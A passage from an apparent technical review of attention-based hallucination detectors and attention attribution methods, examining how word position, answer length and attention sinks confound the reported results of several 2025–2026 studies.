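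However, the network can probably infer a word's position even without position as an input, because the thousands of attention values it receives tend to fall as the caption goes on. The 0.921 therefore does not show that attention works independently of position.

In a test set with equal numbers of true and false objects at each position, position alone cannot predict which objects are false. The balanced network had an AUROC of 0.877 on such a set, compared with 0.923 on ordinary data. Removing the confidence features from the complete detector made little difference (0.929 instead of 0.935), so most of the remaining signal probably comes from attention. This is good evidence that attention patterns across heads contain information about errors beyond position. Some of the 0.877 may still reflect repetition, because the test set was balanced only by position.

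Balanced training hardly improved the ranking, since a network trained on unbalanced data had an AUROC of 0.876 on the same test set. It did raise accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6%, so its main benefit is a better decision threshold.

The hardest cases are false objects near the start of a caption and true objects near the end, because a detector that relies on position will tend to misjudge both. The complete detector classified 62.3% of these correctly, compared with 52.7% for a conventionally trained network, which is barely better than guessing. Some loss of accuracy on these cases is unavoidable because the restored prior deliberately treats early objects as trustworthy.

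Even when attention heads carry information beyond word position, that information may not be visual evidence. Heads may also respond to which object the model is naming, and models are more likely to mention some objects falsely than others, such as chairs in a dining room. Comparing true and false mentions of the same object would test this.

### High image attention during confident errors

A model can attend strongly to the image and still answer incorrectly. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The correct answer was no, but the model answered yes with a probability of 0.58. They applied the model's output step to the vector at each layer to see which answer was more probable at that point. Attention to the image stayed high as "yes" became more probable than "no", and was highest at the layer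 that produced the answer.

Cao and colleagues then examined wrong answers to yes/no questions from MME, a benchmark for vision-language models. The layer with the most attention to the image favoured the correct answer in only 7.7% of these cases. As an alternative, they measured how unevenly attention is spread over neighbouring image patches. For each patch, they added up the attention weights of its four neighbours and subtracted four times its own. A patch with a weight of 0.02 whose neighbours also have 0.02 gives 0, while a patch with 0.06 whose neighbours each have 0.01 gives −0.20. They squared and summed these results, took the square root, and averaged over attention heads to get the layer's Laplacian energy.

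The layer with the lowest energy favoured the correct answer in 43% of cases. The paper interprets this as the truth briefly resurfacing, but choosing yes or no at random would be right half the time. Energy also doubles if every attention weight doubles, so a layer may have low energy because it attends little to the image.

The captioning result is more convincing. At each step, Cao and colleagues chose a layer and subtracted part of that layer's prediction from the final one. This reduced the share of captions with a false object from 50.0% to 40.6% when they chose the layer by energy, but only to 48.0% when they chose it by attention mass.

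The paper does not explicitly control for position, but its analysis of wrong answers compares layers at a single step, so position is the same for all of them and cannot explain the differences. The analysis shows that a model can attend strongly to an image and still be wrong. Without a comparison with correct answers, it can't show how well attention separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Comparing each head with its own normal pattern

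Averaging over heads can hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose one head normally gives the image 0.30 of its attention, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another gives it 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.01. At a false object, the first drops to 0.20 and the second rises to 0.07. The average falls from 0.17 to 0.135, which hides the second head's rise. But that rise is 3 standard deviations, while the first head's drop is only 2, so the rise is the more unusual change.

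In *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a detector that measures how far attention heads deviate from their normal patterns. They track how each head's attention is split among four sources: the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own output so far. A head's normal pattern is its average split over tokens that match the image. For each new token, they measure how far the split is from normal using three log-ratios, which are enough because the four shares always sum to 1. A logistic regression then combines the deviations of all heads.

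Across six models and four benchmarks, the average AUROC was 0.932, with 0.970 on yes/no questions and 0.895 on captions. The score on questions is high partly because of how Wang and colleagues set up the test. They made each model give both answers to every question and tested whether the detector could identify the wrong one. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, the probability the model assigned to the forced answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.970 for the deviations. Much of the task is therefore detecting that the model would have answered differently.

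An ablation on captions of COCO images shows which part of the method matters. With heads averaged within each layer, the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 0.827. Keeping the heads separate raised it to 0.926. Subtracting each head's normal pattern and dividing by its standard deviation left it at 0.926, and the log-ratios brought it to 0.931. Algebra explains why the normal pattern adds nothing. For a feature x with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

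$$w\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+b=\frac{w}{\sigma}\,x+\left(b-\frac{w\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

A logistic regression can therefore learn the same rule from the original numbers. Comparing heads with their normal pattern makes the features easier to interpret, but it doesn't correct for position, because it uses the same normal pattern for every position. A late token has more of the model's own output to attend to, so its attention may deviate from the normal pattern just because it is late. A separate normal pattern for each position would correct for this.

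Wang and colleagues controlled for position when they tested whether the deviations are real. They paired each false object with the nearest true one in the same caption, which also holds the length of the answer constant, and computed the difference for every head. They then compared the pattern of differences between two halves of the captions. This test and a similar one on yes/no questions gave cosine similarities between 0.757 and 0.996, where 1 means the same pattern. Removing the normal trend over positions changed the results by only about 0.03.

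The deviations are therefore not just a side effect of position. But this test measures the average pattern over many objects, whereas a detector has to classify each object individually. Wang and colleagues report no AUROC for the matched pairs, so it is unknown how much of the detector's success on captions depends on position.

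## Do attention-based error detectors survive control for answer length?

In many tests, wrong answers are longer than right ones, so a detector can catch many of the errors just by measuring length. Attention features also change with length. A detector that averages attention over a whole answer may therefore work partly because of length, much as a caption detector may work partly because of word position.

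### Length as a rival detector

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from three datasets, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge which answers were right. They then compared error detectors with simple statistics of answer length. Some of the methods compare ten answers the model gave to the same question. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the three datasets.

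| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy (how much the ten answers differ in meaning) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore (how much their internal vectors differ) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of the ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of the ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

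For each model, the best length statistic performed nearly as well as the best detector, though the best statistic differed between models. For Mistral, mean length beat four of the five other detectors tested. Some detectors also correlate strongly with length, such as Eigenscore (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral). None of these detectors uses attention weights, so the comparison shows how strong a baseline length is, but not how much attention-based detectors depend on it.

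The way researchers label answers can create part of the link between length and error. Many studies count an answer as correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer, as measured by ROUGE. Janiak and colleagues found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual threshold, even when they were right. On one dataset, perplexity detected Mistral's errors with an AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE labels and 0.584 under GPT-4o-mini's. (The paper reports a 45.9% drop, which is relative to the lower figure. The drop relative to the higher one is 31%.) Repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no facts, raised the AUROC under ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964.

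### How attention features absorb length

Length can predict errors even better when a benchmark supplies the answers. In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) gave models ready-made right and wrong answers to read and computed features from their attention. On samples of 300 answers, length alone had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on MedHallu (medical questions) and 0.56 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). In HaluEval, a few percent of the shortest quarter of answers are wrong, compared with about 99% of the longest quarter. In the other two benchmarks, wrong answers tend to be slightly shorter than right ones, so a detector that learned from HaluEval to flag long answers would tend to flag the right ones.

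An attention feature can also contain information about length. With uniform attention under a causal mask, token i attends to itself with a weight of 1/i. The average of these weights is 0.29 over a text of 10 tokens and 0.05 over a text of 100. Dahlem and colleagues point out that this affects LLM-Check, an earlier detector that uses each token's attention to itself. If the score is the average logarithm of these weights, the two texts score −1.5 and −3.6, although attention is uniform in both.

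A simple formula may not remove the effect of length. One feature that Dahlem and colleagues computed from GPT-2's attention had a correlation of 0.78 with length. Dividing it by √n, where n is the number of tokens, changed the correlation to −0.61, probably because the feature grew with length but more slowly than √n. The table shows what happens if the feature grows in proportion to n^0.2.

| Number of tokens | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
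|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 1.58 | 2.51 | 3.98 |
| Divided by √n | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Divided by n to the power of 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by length overcorrects here, so long texts score too low instead of too high. A length correction works only if it matches how fast the feature grows with length, and that rate can differ between features, heads and models.

### Comparing answers of similar length

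Dahlem and colleagues avoid having to choose a formula by comparing answers only with others of similar length. They compute a length-controlled AUROC in four steps:

1. Sort the answers by length and divide them into bins with equal numbers of answers. Use the smallest number of bins for which every bin contains at least 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the rank correlation between score and length in every bin lies between −0.10 and 0.10.
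2. In each bin, fit a straight line that predicts the detector's score from length, and subtract the prediction from the score.
3. Compute the AUROC of the remaining scores in each bin.
4. Average these AUROCs, weighting each bin by its number of pairs.

If bin b contains $n_b^{+}$ wrong answers and $n_b^{-}$ right ones, the result is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{LC}}=\sum_b w_b\,\mathrm{AUROC}_b,\qquad w_b=\frac{n_b^{+}\,n_b^{-}}{\sum_c n_c^{+}\,n_c^{-}}$$

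Suppose a bin of short answers has 90 right and 10 wrong, and a bin of long answers has 20 right and 80 wrong. A detector that can only tell short from long has an ordinary AUROC of 0.85, but it gives every answer within a bin the same score, so its length-controlled AUROC is 0.5. Another detector has an AUROC of 0.60 in the short bin, which has 900 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and 0.70 in the long bin, which has 1,600. Its length-controlled AUROC is (900 × 0.60 + 1,600 × 0.70) / 2,500 ≈ 0.66.

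If wrong answers are longer even within a bin, controlling for length with the straight line can also remove differences between right and wrong answers that have another cause. The result also depends mostly on lengths at which right and wrong answers are both common. A bin with 99 wrong answers and one right answer has only 99 right-wrong pairs, while an evenly divided bin of the same size has 2,500.

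### What remains after the control

Dahlem and colleagues compute their main features by treating attention as a network in which the weights link the tokens. One such feature, conductance, is low when the network can be split into two parts with few links between them. Controlling for length lowered AUROCs by up to 0.28. On HaluEval, the AUROC for conductance in the small language model Pythia-160M fell by 0.13. It typically fell by about 0.09 for features from the model's internal vectors and did not fall for the model's uncertainty about its next word.

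The paper's summary gives a range of 0.62 to 0.84 for the network features after controlling for answer length, and presents this as evidence that they measure more than length. But in the main table, only 15 of the 45 combinations of model, benchmark and network feature reach 0.62.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Network features after control | Results of at least 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.55–0.84 | 11 of 15 |
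| MedHallu | 0.74 | 0.53–0.68 | 4 of 15 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.56 | 0.53–0.61 | 0 of 15 |

Most of the good results come from HaluEval, where the control for length is least reliable because right and wrong answers overlap only in the middle of the length range. Dahlem and colleagues call the HaluEval figures the most confounded of the three. On TruthfulQA, where length hardly matters, the features do little better than chance. This may be because its answers are short, with a median of 10 tokens, or because the errors come from missing knowledge and leave no trace in attention. The experiments cannot distinguish these explanations.

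The figures also depend on knowing in advance whether a high or a low value indicates an error. Dahlem and colleagues used the labels to pick the better direction, so an AUROC of 0.38 counts as 0.62, and nothing can score below 0.5. The choice matters because wrong answers tended to have low conductance on HaluEval but high conductance on MedHallu. The direction was the same at all lengths in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Dahlem and colleagues expect 50 to 100 labelled examples to be enough to set the direction and the threshold for a new task.

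Attention seems to contain some information about errors beyond answer length, but much less than the uncontrolled figures imply. LLM-Check's attention score had a length-controlled AUROC between 0.52 and 0.77, with the highest values again on HaluEval. The network features also worked on five newer models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the main features scored between 0.66 and 0.79 on HaluEval. For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier combining three of the features scored 0.72 on HaluEval, 0.61 on TruthfulQA and 0.55 on MedHallu.

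### When correcting a feature changes a classifier

A length correction can make a large difference to one classifier and none at all to another. Let x be an attention feature and g(n) the amount to subtract from it for a text of n tokens. A linear classifier that receives the corrected feature and also g(n) computes

$$w\,\bigl(x-g(n)\bigr)+v\,g(n)+b \;=\; w\,x+(v-w)\,g(n)+b$$

The right-hand side is a classifier that uses the uncorrected feature, with a different coefficient for g(n). Both versions of the feature therefore allow the same predictions, and training finds the same best ones, though small differences can arise if training penalises large coefficients. A classifier that does not receive g(n) cannot do the subtraction, so correcting x can change its predictions greatly. The same holds for logistic regression, which many of these detectors use, because it only converts the linear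 score into a probability.

The four invented answers below show both cases. At each length, the wrong answer has slightly higher attention entropy than the right one.

| Answer | Tokens | Entropy | Entropy − log n | Entropy − 0.65 log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 3.0 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Wrong | 100 | 3.5 | −1.1 | 0.5 |
| Right | 10,000 | 6.0 | −3.2 | 0.0 |
| Wrong | 10,000 | 6.5 | −2.7 | 0.5 |

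A detector that uses only entropy has an AUROC of 0.75, because the short wrong answer scores lower than the long right one. Subtracting log n overcorrects, so the long wrong answer scores lower than the short right one, and the AUROC is again 0.75. A classifier given both entropy and log n can learn the factor of 0.65 and separate the answers perfectly. Subtracting log n beforehand would not help this classifier, because it would learn to add 0.35 log n back.

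The argument applies only to subtracting a function that the classifier receives as an input. Dividing entropy by log n gives a value that no weighted sum of entropy and log n can match, so this correction can affect even a classifier that receives log n. A classifier that receives n instead of log n also cannot subtract log n exactly.

Classifiers can also infer length from attention. A head that attends uniformly to n tokens has entropy log n, so a linear classifier that receives the entropy of every head could use that head to correct the others for length, or to predict errors from length. On a benchmark like HaluEval, the second use would raise the AUROC a lot without any information about evidence. To find out what attention adds, researchers have to compare the detector with one that uses only length, or match right and wrong answers by length, as *HaloProbe* did with word position.

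### Attention to images during long reasoning

In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) included length in the classifier. They studied three vision-language models that write out their reasoning before answering a question about an image. They measured the attention mass on the image in six layers at five points during the reasoning, and combined the five values into one score. For every model and benchmark, attention to the image fell during at least 94% of responses. In the larger of the two Qwen models, for example, it fell from 0.17 to 0.04 on HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images.

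Dilution by the growing text could alone produce such a fall, so the score could be an indirect measure of length. Its correlation with length was −0.43 overall and between −0.41 and −0.59 within each model. Raghu and Pandev therefore trained logistic regressions to predict correct answers from the score and length together. They trained on one benchmark and tested on another, for six transfers per model and 18 in all, and repeated each with ten different splits of the data. In 148 of the 180 splits, more attention to the image predicted a correct answer after accounting for length. The score contributed more than length to the predictions in 10 of the 18 transfers.

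This is decent evidence that the score does not only measure length, because if it did, we would not expect its coefficient to keep the same sign. The evidence is weaker than 180 independent tests would provide, since all these splits come from only nine combinations of model and training benchmark. The classifier can also remove only a linear effect of length, which leaves some dilution in the score because dilution is not linear. For example, if a head attends uniformly to 500 image tokens, 100 prompt tokens and the reasoning so far, the image's share of attention falls by 0.52 over the first 1,000 tokens of reasoning and by 0.12 over the next 1,000.

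Even when the score's sign is stable, the score may not help detect errors. Adding two measures of image attention to a detector based on the model's uncertainty about its words raised the AUROC in only 4 of the 18 transfers, and lowered it on average by 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the model. Raghu and Pandev attribute this to differences between tasks. On MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level exam questions, two of the models made significantly more errors when they were confident but had paid little attention to the image. On MathVista, confident answers with little attention to the image were not especially error-prone, perhaps because a model can read the numbers off a diagram once and then calculate without looking back.

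### How other detectors deal with length

The lookback ratio of Chuang and colleagues corrects for length by comparing averages per token. Under uniform attention, the ratio is 0.5 for any length. An attention sink can reintroduce the length effect. Suppose the context has 300 tokens, the first token always receives 0.6 of the attention, and the head divides the rest evenly among all other tokens. The ratio is then 0.72 after 20 generated tokens and 0.78 after 200. A classifier could wrongly treat this increase as growing reliance on the context.

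*Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* uses raw attention entropy, with no correction for length, to detect wrong solutions to mathematical problems. It reports neither a length-only baseline nor a test with length as an input. The largest gain was on competition problems with Qwen2.5-3B, where attention features had an AUROC of 0.658, compared with 0.582 for features of the model's output. In this classifier, high maximum entropy during the solution predicted failure, while high mean entropy predicted success.

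Length alone could produce that pattern. With uniform attention and a 100-token prompt, the maximum exceeds the mean by about 0.31 for a 100-token solution and by about 0.60 for a 400-token solution. A classifier that adds the maximum and subtracts the mean would rate the longer solution as more likely to be wrong. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, some or all of the gain could come from length.

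Attention entropy does not always reflect answer length, though. On HaluEval, where length almost perfectly predicts whether an answer is right, Dahlem and colleagues found that mean attention entropy differed between right and wrong answers by only 0.04 standard deviations. Conductance differed by 2.6 standard deviations before any control for length.

Van Dijk's detector uses divergence from uniform attention, which also depends on length, but van Dijk tested answer length as a separate predictor, along with prompt length, the number of digits in the answer and whether the answer ended with punctuation. For Llama-3.2-3B on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, each of these predictors was close to chance or had a weak relation in the opposite direction, while the attention detector had an AUROC of 0.835. A simple tendency for wrong answers to be longer therefore cannot explain that result.

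This check covers one of three models and one of four datasets. It excludes the mathematical problems, where the AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.95 and the length of a solution may well be related to whether it is right. Length is sometimes informative even on TriviaQA, where Janiak and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.640 for answer length with Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different models and labels. Van Dijk used string matching to find the reference answer, which can favour long answers if any mention of the right name counts.

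An answer's text also contains clues other than its length. On HaluBench, a collection of answers with the passages that should support them, Volodichev and colleagues trained a classifier on the words of the answers alone. It had an AUROC of 0.84. Judging whether a passage supports an answer requires reading the passage, so the classifier must have relied on differences in wording between the supported and unsupported answers. Volodichev and colleagues therefore filtered the collection before testing their attention features on it.

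They then added attention features to detectors that already used other signals from the same model. This significantly raised the F1 score in 6 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and never significantly lowered it. On question-answering data from RAGTruth, adding seven attention features to features of the output probabilities raised F1 from 0.43–0.47 to 0.53–0.57. On the filtered HaluBench, adding 64 features based on attention sinks to a detector built on the model's internal vectors raised F1 from 0.742 to 0.791 for the largest model.

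The HaluBench gain is the better evidence that attention adds something beyond length, because internal vectors can already contain information about length, as Eigenscore's high correlations with length show. But the detector compressed those vectors to 64 numbers, which may have removed the length information, and no feature set in the main comparison includes answer length. Adding answer length to the internal vectors before adding the attention features would show whether attention still helps.

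## Do corrected weights describe more faithfully what the model used?

Some people correct attention weights to find the parts of a text that are relevant to a question, and others do it to find the parts that influenced the model's output. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, draw nearly the same distinction, between sources that support a statement and sources that influence it. The two aims conflict when a model relied on an irrelevant passage because that passage came first.

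### The same attention weights in two models

Suppose a model answers a question after reading five passages. The first is irrelevant and the fourth contains the answer. The first passage gets an attention mass of 0.30 and the fourth gets 0.12, while their position priors are 0.25 and 0.06. Dividing attention by the prior gives 1.2 for the first passage and 2.0 for the fourth, which reverses their ranking.

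Two models could both have these weights but use the passages differently. In model A, the tokens of the first passage have short value vectors, so the attention on them has little effect. In model B, these value vectors have ordinary length and later layers use them. An ablation can distinguish the two models by masking one passage at a time and measuring how much the log-probability of the model's own answer falls.

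| | First passage | Fourth passage |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Attention divided by position prior | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Fall when masked, model A | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Fall when masked, model B | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The corrected weights point to the relevant passage in both models, but they are faithful only for model A. For model B, the raw weights are faithful and the correction makes them less so. To check whether model B used the first passage because of its position, one could move that passage to the middle and mask it there. If the fall caused by masking shrinks from 1.5 to 0.2, model B used the passage because it came first.

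Whether one masks the passage or deletes it matters here. Deleting the first passage moves every other passage forward, so the second becomes the first and may gain the advantage of that position. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids this by changing the attention mask so that no token can attend to the removed tokens, while the others keep their positions. But masking also makes the softmax raise all the remaining weights, by 43% in a row where the removed passage had 0.30 of the attention.

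### Learning from ablations how much each head matters

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use ablations to decide how to combine the attention heads. Their method, AT2, scores a source (a token, sentence or passage) by adding up its attention mass in every head, with one learned coefficient θ per head:

$$\tau_i=\sum_{h}\theta_h\,a_h(i)$$

Here a is the attention that source i receives from the response, averaged over the response's tokens. AT2 learns the coefficients in four steps:

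1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's responses to them.
2. For each prompt, make 32 random ablations that each mask every source with a probability of one half.
3. Record the probability p of the original response under each ablation, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the sources left in place correlate as strongly as possible with these numbers.

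Writing v for an ablation, with v = 1 for a source that stays and 0 for one that is masked, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathrm{corr}_v\!\left(\sum_i v_i\,\tau_i,\;\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\right)$$

averaged over the training examples. The training costs about as much as 64,000 runs of the model, but a new response then needs no ablations at all.

Suppose one head gives the first passage a weight of 0.60 and the fourth 0.10, mostly because of position, and another head gives them 0.05 and 0.30. Averaging the two heads gives scores of 0.325 and 0.20, so the first passage ranks higher. Multiplying the first head's weights by 0.1 and the second's by 1 before adding them gives 0.11 and 0.31, so the fourth passage ranks higher.

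AT2 would learn such coefficients only for a model like A. In model B, masking the first passage lowers the probability of the answer, so training would keep a high coefficient on the head that favours that passage. AT2 is therefore a method for finding what the model used, relevant or not. It doesn't correct specifically for position, length or token frequency. Each head's coefficient is the same for every token in every text, so AT2 can't correct a head whose attention to the first passage affects the answer in one text but not in another.

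Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models and six datasets, with 400 examples from each dataset. They measured how much the log-probability of the response fell without the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random ablations. AT2 consistently did better than both gradients and averaging all heads. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each response, which takes 32 to 256 ablations per response. The advantage over averaging was large for Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model for which averaging worked poorly.

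Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the coefficients worked nearly as well when learned from a general collection of instructions as when learned from the task itself, which suggests that the coefficients describe the model more than the dataset. The comparison with averaging and gradients slightly favors AT2, because AT2 learned from the same kind of ablation that the test uses. But the separate linear models also had that advantage, and AT2 performed about as well as they did.

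Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to prune the context in HotpotQA, where each question needs two passages and most of the others are distractors. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. Over 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than pruning with scores from average attention or from 32 ablations per question.

That result is useful, but it tests whether the passages are relevant as well as whether the model used them. If a distractor had misled the model in its first answer, a perfectly faithful method would score that distractor highly and keep it. Pruning works when the model mostly used the right passages the first time.

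### Removing attention that has no effect

Attention sinks are the clearest case in which a correction could make weights more faithful, because many sinks pass on almost nothing. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested this in ten vision-language models. They asked the models about small details in large photographs, with a known box around the relevant object. They counted an image patch as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the average attention per image patch.

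The keys of these patches pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the model's text sink, the text token that draws the most attention from the question. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the component of each sink's key along this direction to the median for all image patches, and left the queries and values unchanged. The table shows the four models that have strong sinks and let every layer attend to the whole input.

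| Model | Largest share of image attention on one patch | Most-attended patch is in the box | Accuracy | Agreement with original answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.25 → 0.04 | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.24 → 0.05 | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.34 → 0.05 | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.57 → 0.02 | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% | 97% |

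The attention map changed a great deal, but the answers hardly changed. The attention that the image sinks lost went back to the text sink, whose share rose by 0.10 to 0.21. The object in the box gained no attention and ranked higher only because the image sinks no longer outranked it. In the layer where they were strongest, the image sinks had held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output.

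This is good evidence that a map without these sinks is more faithful than the raw one. Zhang and colleagues also call the cleaned map a record of where the model looks, but the experiment shows only that the removed attention had little effect, not that the remaining attention had much. When they forced the freed attention onto the image, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times and accuracy stayed the same. Testing the remaining attention would require blocking attention to the patches that rank highest in the cleaned map.

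The cleaned map is better for finding the object. Zhang and colleagues cropped the image to the most-attended region and showed the crop to the model during its reasoning. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the object in 78% of cases with the raw map and 10% with the cleaned one. Across 28 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points with the raw map and 4.1 with the cleaned one.

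The same edit can also remove something a model uses. In Gemma-4, most layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, which often does not reach the text sink, so a few image patches act as sinks instead. These patches have value vectors of ordinary length. Editing the patches in the 12-billion-parameter version changed 15% of the answers and did not clear the map. In Qwen3-VL-2B, which has only weak sinks, the edit lowered accuracy from 68% to 61%. Accuracy recovered when Zhang and colleagues left the first quarter of the layers unedited.

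A sink that adds no information of its own may still affect what other tokens contribute. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found that the first token's value vector tends to point away from those of other tokens in text models. They argue that the sink cancels weak contributions from many irrelevant tokens. If they are right, a full account of the head's output has to include the sink, though a heat map of relevant words can omit it.

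### Raw and corrected weights under token removal

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also made one of the few direct comparisons between raw and corrected weights. Their correction extends norm-weighted attention by including the direction of each vector. If o is the output for a token and f(x) is the vector that another token passes on, the contribution weight is

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\langle o_i,\;\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}=\alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos\bigl(o_i,f(x_j)\bigr)$$

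The weights sum to 1, and a token whose contribution opposes the output gets a negative weight. In this invented example, the output is (0.3, 0).

| Token | Attention weight | Vector passed on | Norm-weighted score | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.6 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.30 | −1 |
| "refund" | 0.3 | (2, 1) | 0.67 | 2 |
| "late" | 0.1 | (0, −3) | 0.30 | 0 |

Norm-weighting gives the start token and "late" the same score, although the start token's vector opposes the output and the vector for "late" is perpendicular to it. But a token with a contribution weight of 0 can still affect the output. Without "late", the output would be (0.3, 0.3), which points in a different direction.

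To compare the measures, Cunningham and Muça Cirone averaged each token's score over the later tokens that can attend to it. They then set the vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the text. They repeated this with the lowest-scoring tokens, whose removal should do little harm. They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on mathematical problems and educational web pages.

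Raw attention did worst, norm-weighting did better, and contribution weights did best in every setting. On three question-answering tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, contribution weights also preserved accuracy best when most tokens had been removed. These results support norm-weighting as an explanation more strongly than Ogasa and Arase's detector results did, and they suggest that a vector's direction matters as well as its length.

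In this comparison, Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded attention sinks from removal, so the main test covers only ordinary tokens. All the measures also use the same average over later tokens, which leaves some of the causal mask's counting bias in each of them. The results therefore show that including the value vectors helps, but not whether removing the effect of position does.

The closest test of position correction comes from models that discard image patches to save computation. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) fits an exponential curve to the average attention at each position and uses it to correct the weights before choosing which patches to keep. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, the correction improved three pruning methods, with larger gains when fewer patches remained.

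This resembles a sufficiency test, but the score is the share of correct answers. A faithfulness test would measure how often the pruned model gives the same answer as the full model, including when that answer is wrong. The method also suppresses attention to padding (blank areas added to fill out the image), so not all of the gain comes from correcting position bias.

A third comparison shows how much the choice of reference matters when a method subtracts one. In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) explain BERT classifiers by subtracting the internal vectors at the same position in a reference text from each token's own. They multiply the difference by the gradient and by the attention the token receives. The classifier gives the reference text a probability below 0.001 for the class being explained. The table shows how much the predicted probability falls as they remove the highest-scoring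 tokens, averaged over four datasets of reviews.

| Method | Fall in probability |
|---|---|
| Raw attention from the last layer | 0.39 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 |
| Contrast with references from another class | 0.70 |
| Contrast with random references | 0.52 |
| Contrast with references from the same class | 0.13 |

Subtracting a reference from the same class leaves an explanation much worse than raw attention, because the reference contains the same kind of evidence. A position prior estimated from ordinary texts carries a milder version of this risk if relevant words tend to appear in the same positions. How much the method improves on raw attention is less certain, because Han and colleagues discard contrasts that do badly on one deletion test and then evaluate the method with another.

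They also compared the rankings each method gives for different classes. Raw attention and rollout ranked the tokens identically across classes, with a Kendall's τ of 1.00 on all four datasets, because their weights do not depend on the class being explained. Correcting the weights using only position, length or token type does not make them depend on the class.

None of the studies of position, length or token frequency described so far tests its correction alone by removing tokens from a trained text model's input, first in the order of the raw weights and then in the order of the corrected ones. The comparisons above come close, but each either changes something else as well or measures results against the correct answers instead of the model's own answers.

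### Selecting heads by their effect

The choice of heads may matter as much as any correction within a head. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, explain individual words in the output of vision-language models. For each word, they estimate how much its score (its logit in that layer) would fall if a head could no longer attend to the helpful image patches. Let A be the head's weights, G the gradient of the word's score with respect to each weight, and Ḡ the average gradient weighted by attention. For a set R of blocked patches, the estimated fall is

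$$\Delta(R)\approx\frac{\sum_{j\in R}A_j\,(G_j-\bar G)}{1-\sum_{j\in R}A_j}$$

The denominator accounts for the softmax, which redistributes the blocked attention to the remaining tokens. Suppose a patch has a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of 3, and the other tokens have a total weight of 0.8 and a gradient of 0.5. The weighted average gradient is 1, so the estimate is 0.2 × (3 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.5. If the other tokens also had a gradient of 3, the estimate would be 0, because they could replace the patch completely.

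WISH keeps the heads with the highest estimates and combines their gradient maps into a heat map, after filtering out isolated spots. Wahba and colleagues tested the maps on six models and four datasets. In the deletion test, they replaced the highest-ranked parts of the image with a uniform colour and measured how much the word's probability fell. In the insertion test, they restored those parts in a blurred image. WISH did better than raw attention in 47 of 48 comparisons, and in the remaining one the difference was 0.01.

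WISH uses both gradients and selected heads, and either could explain this. An ablation on the PASCAL VOC photographs separates their effects. The scores are deletion-test averages over the six models, and higher is better.

| Map | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Raw attention | 1.61 |
| WISH with randomly chosen heads | 1.05 |
| WISH with all heads that have a positive estimate | 1.76 |
| WISH with selected heads | 2.21 |

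Most of the improvement over raw attention comes from selecting heads. Without a good selection, gradients and filtering bring only a small gain, or a loss if the heads are random.

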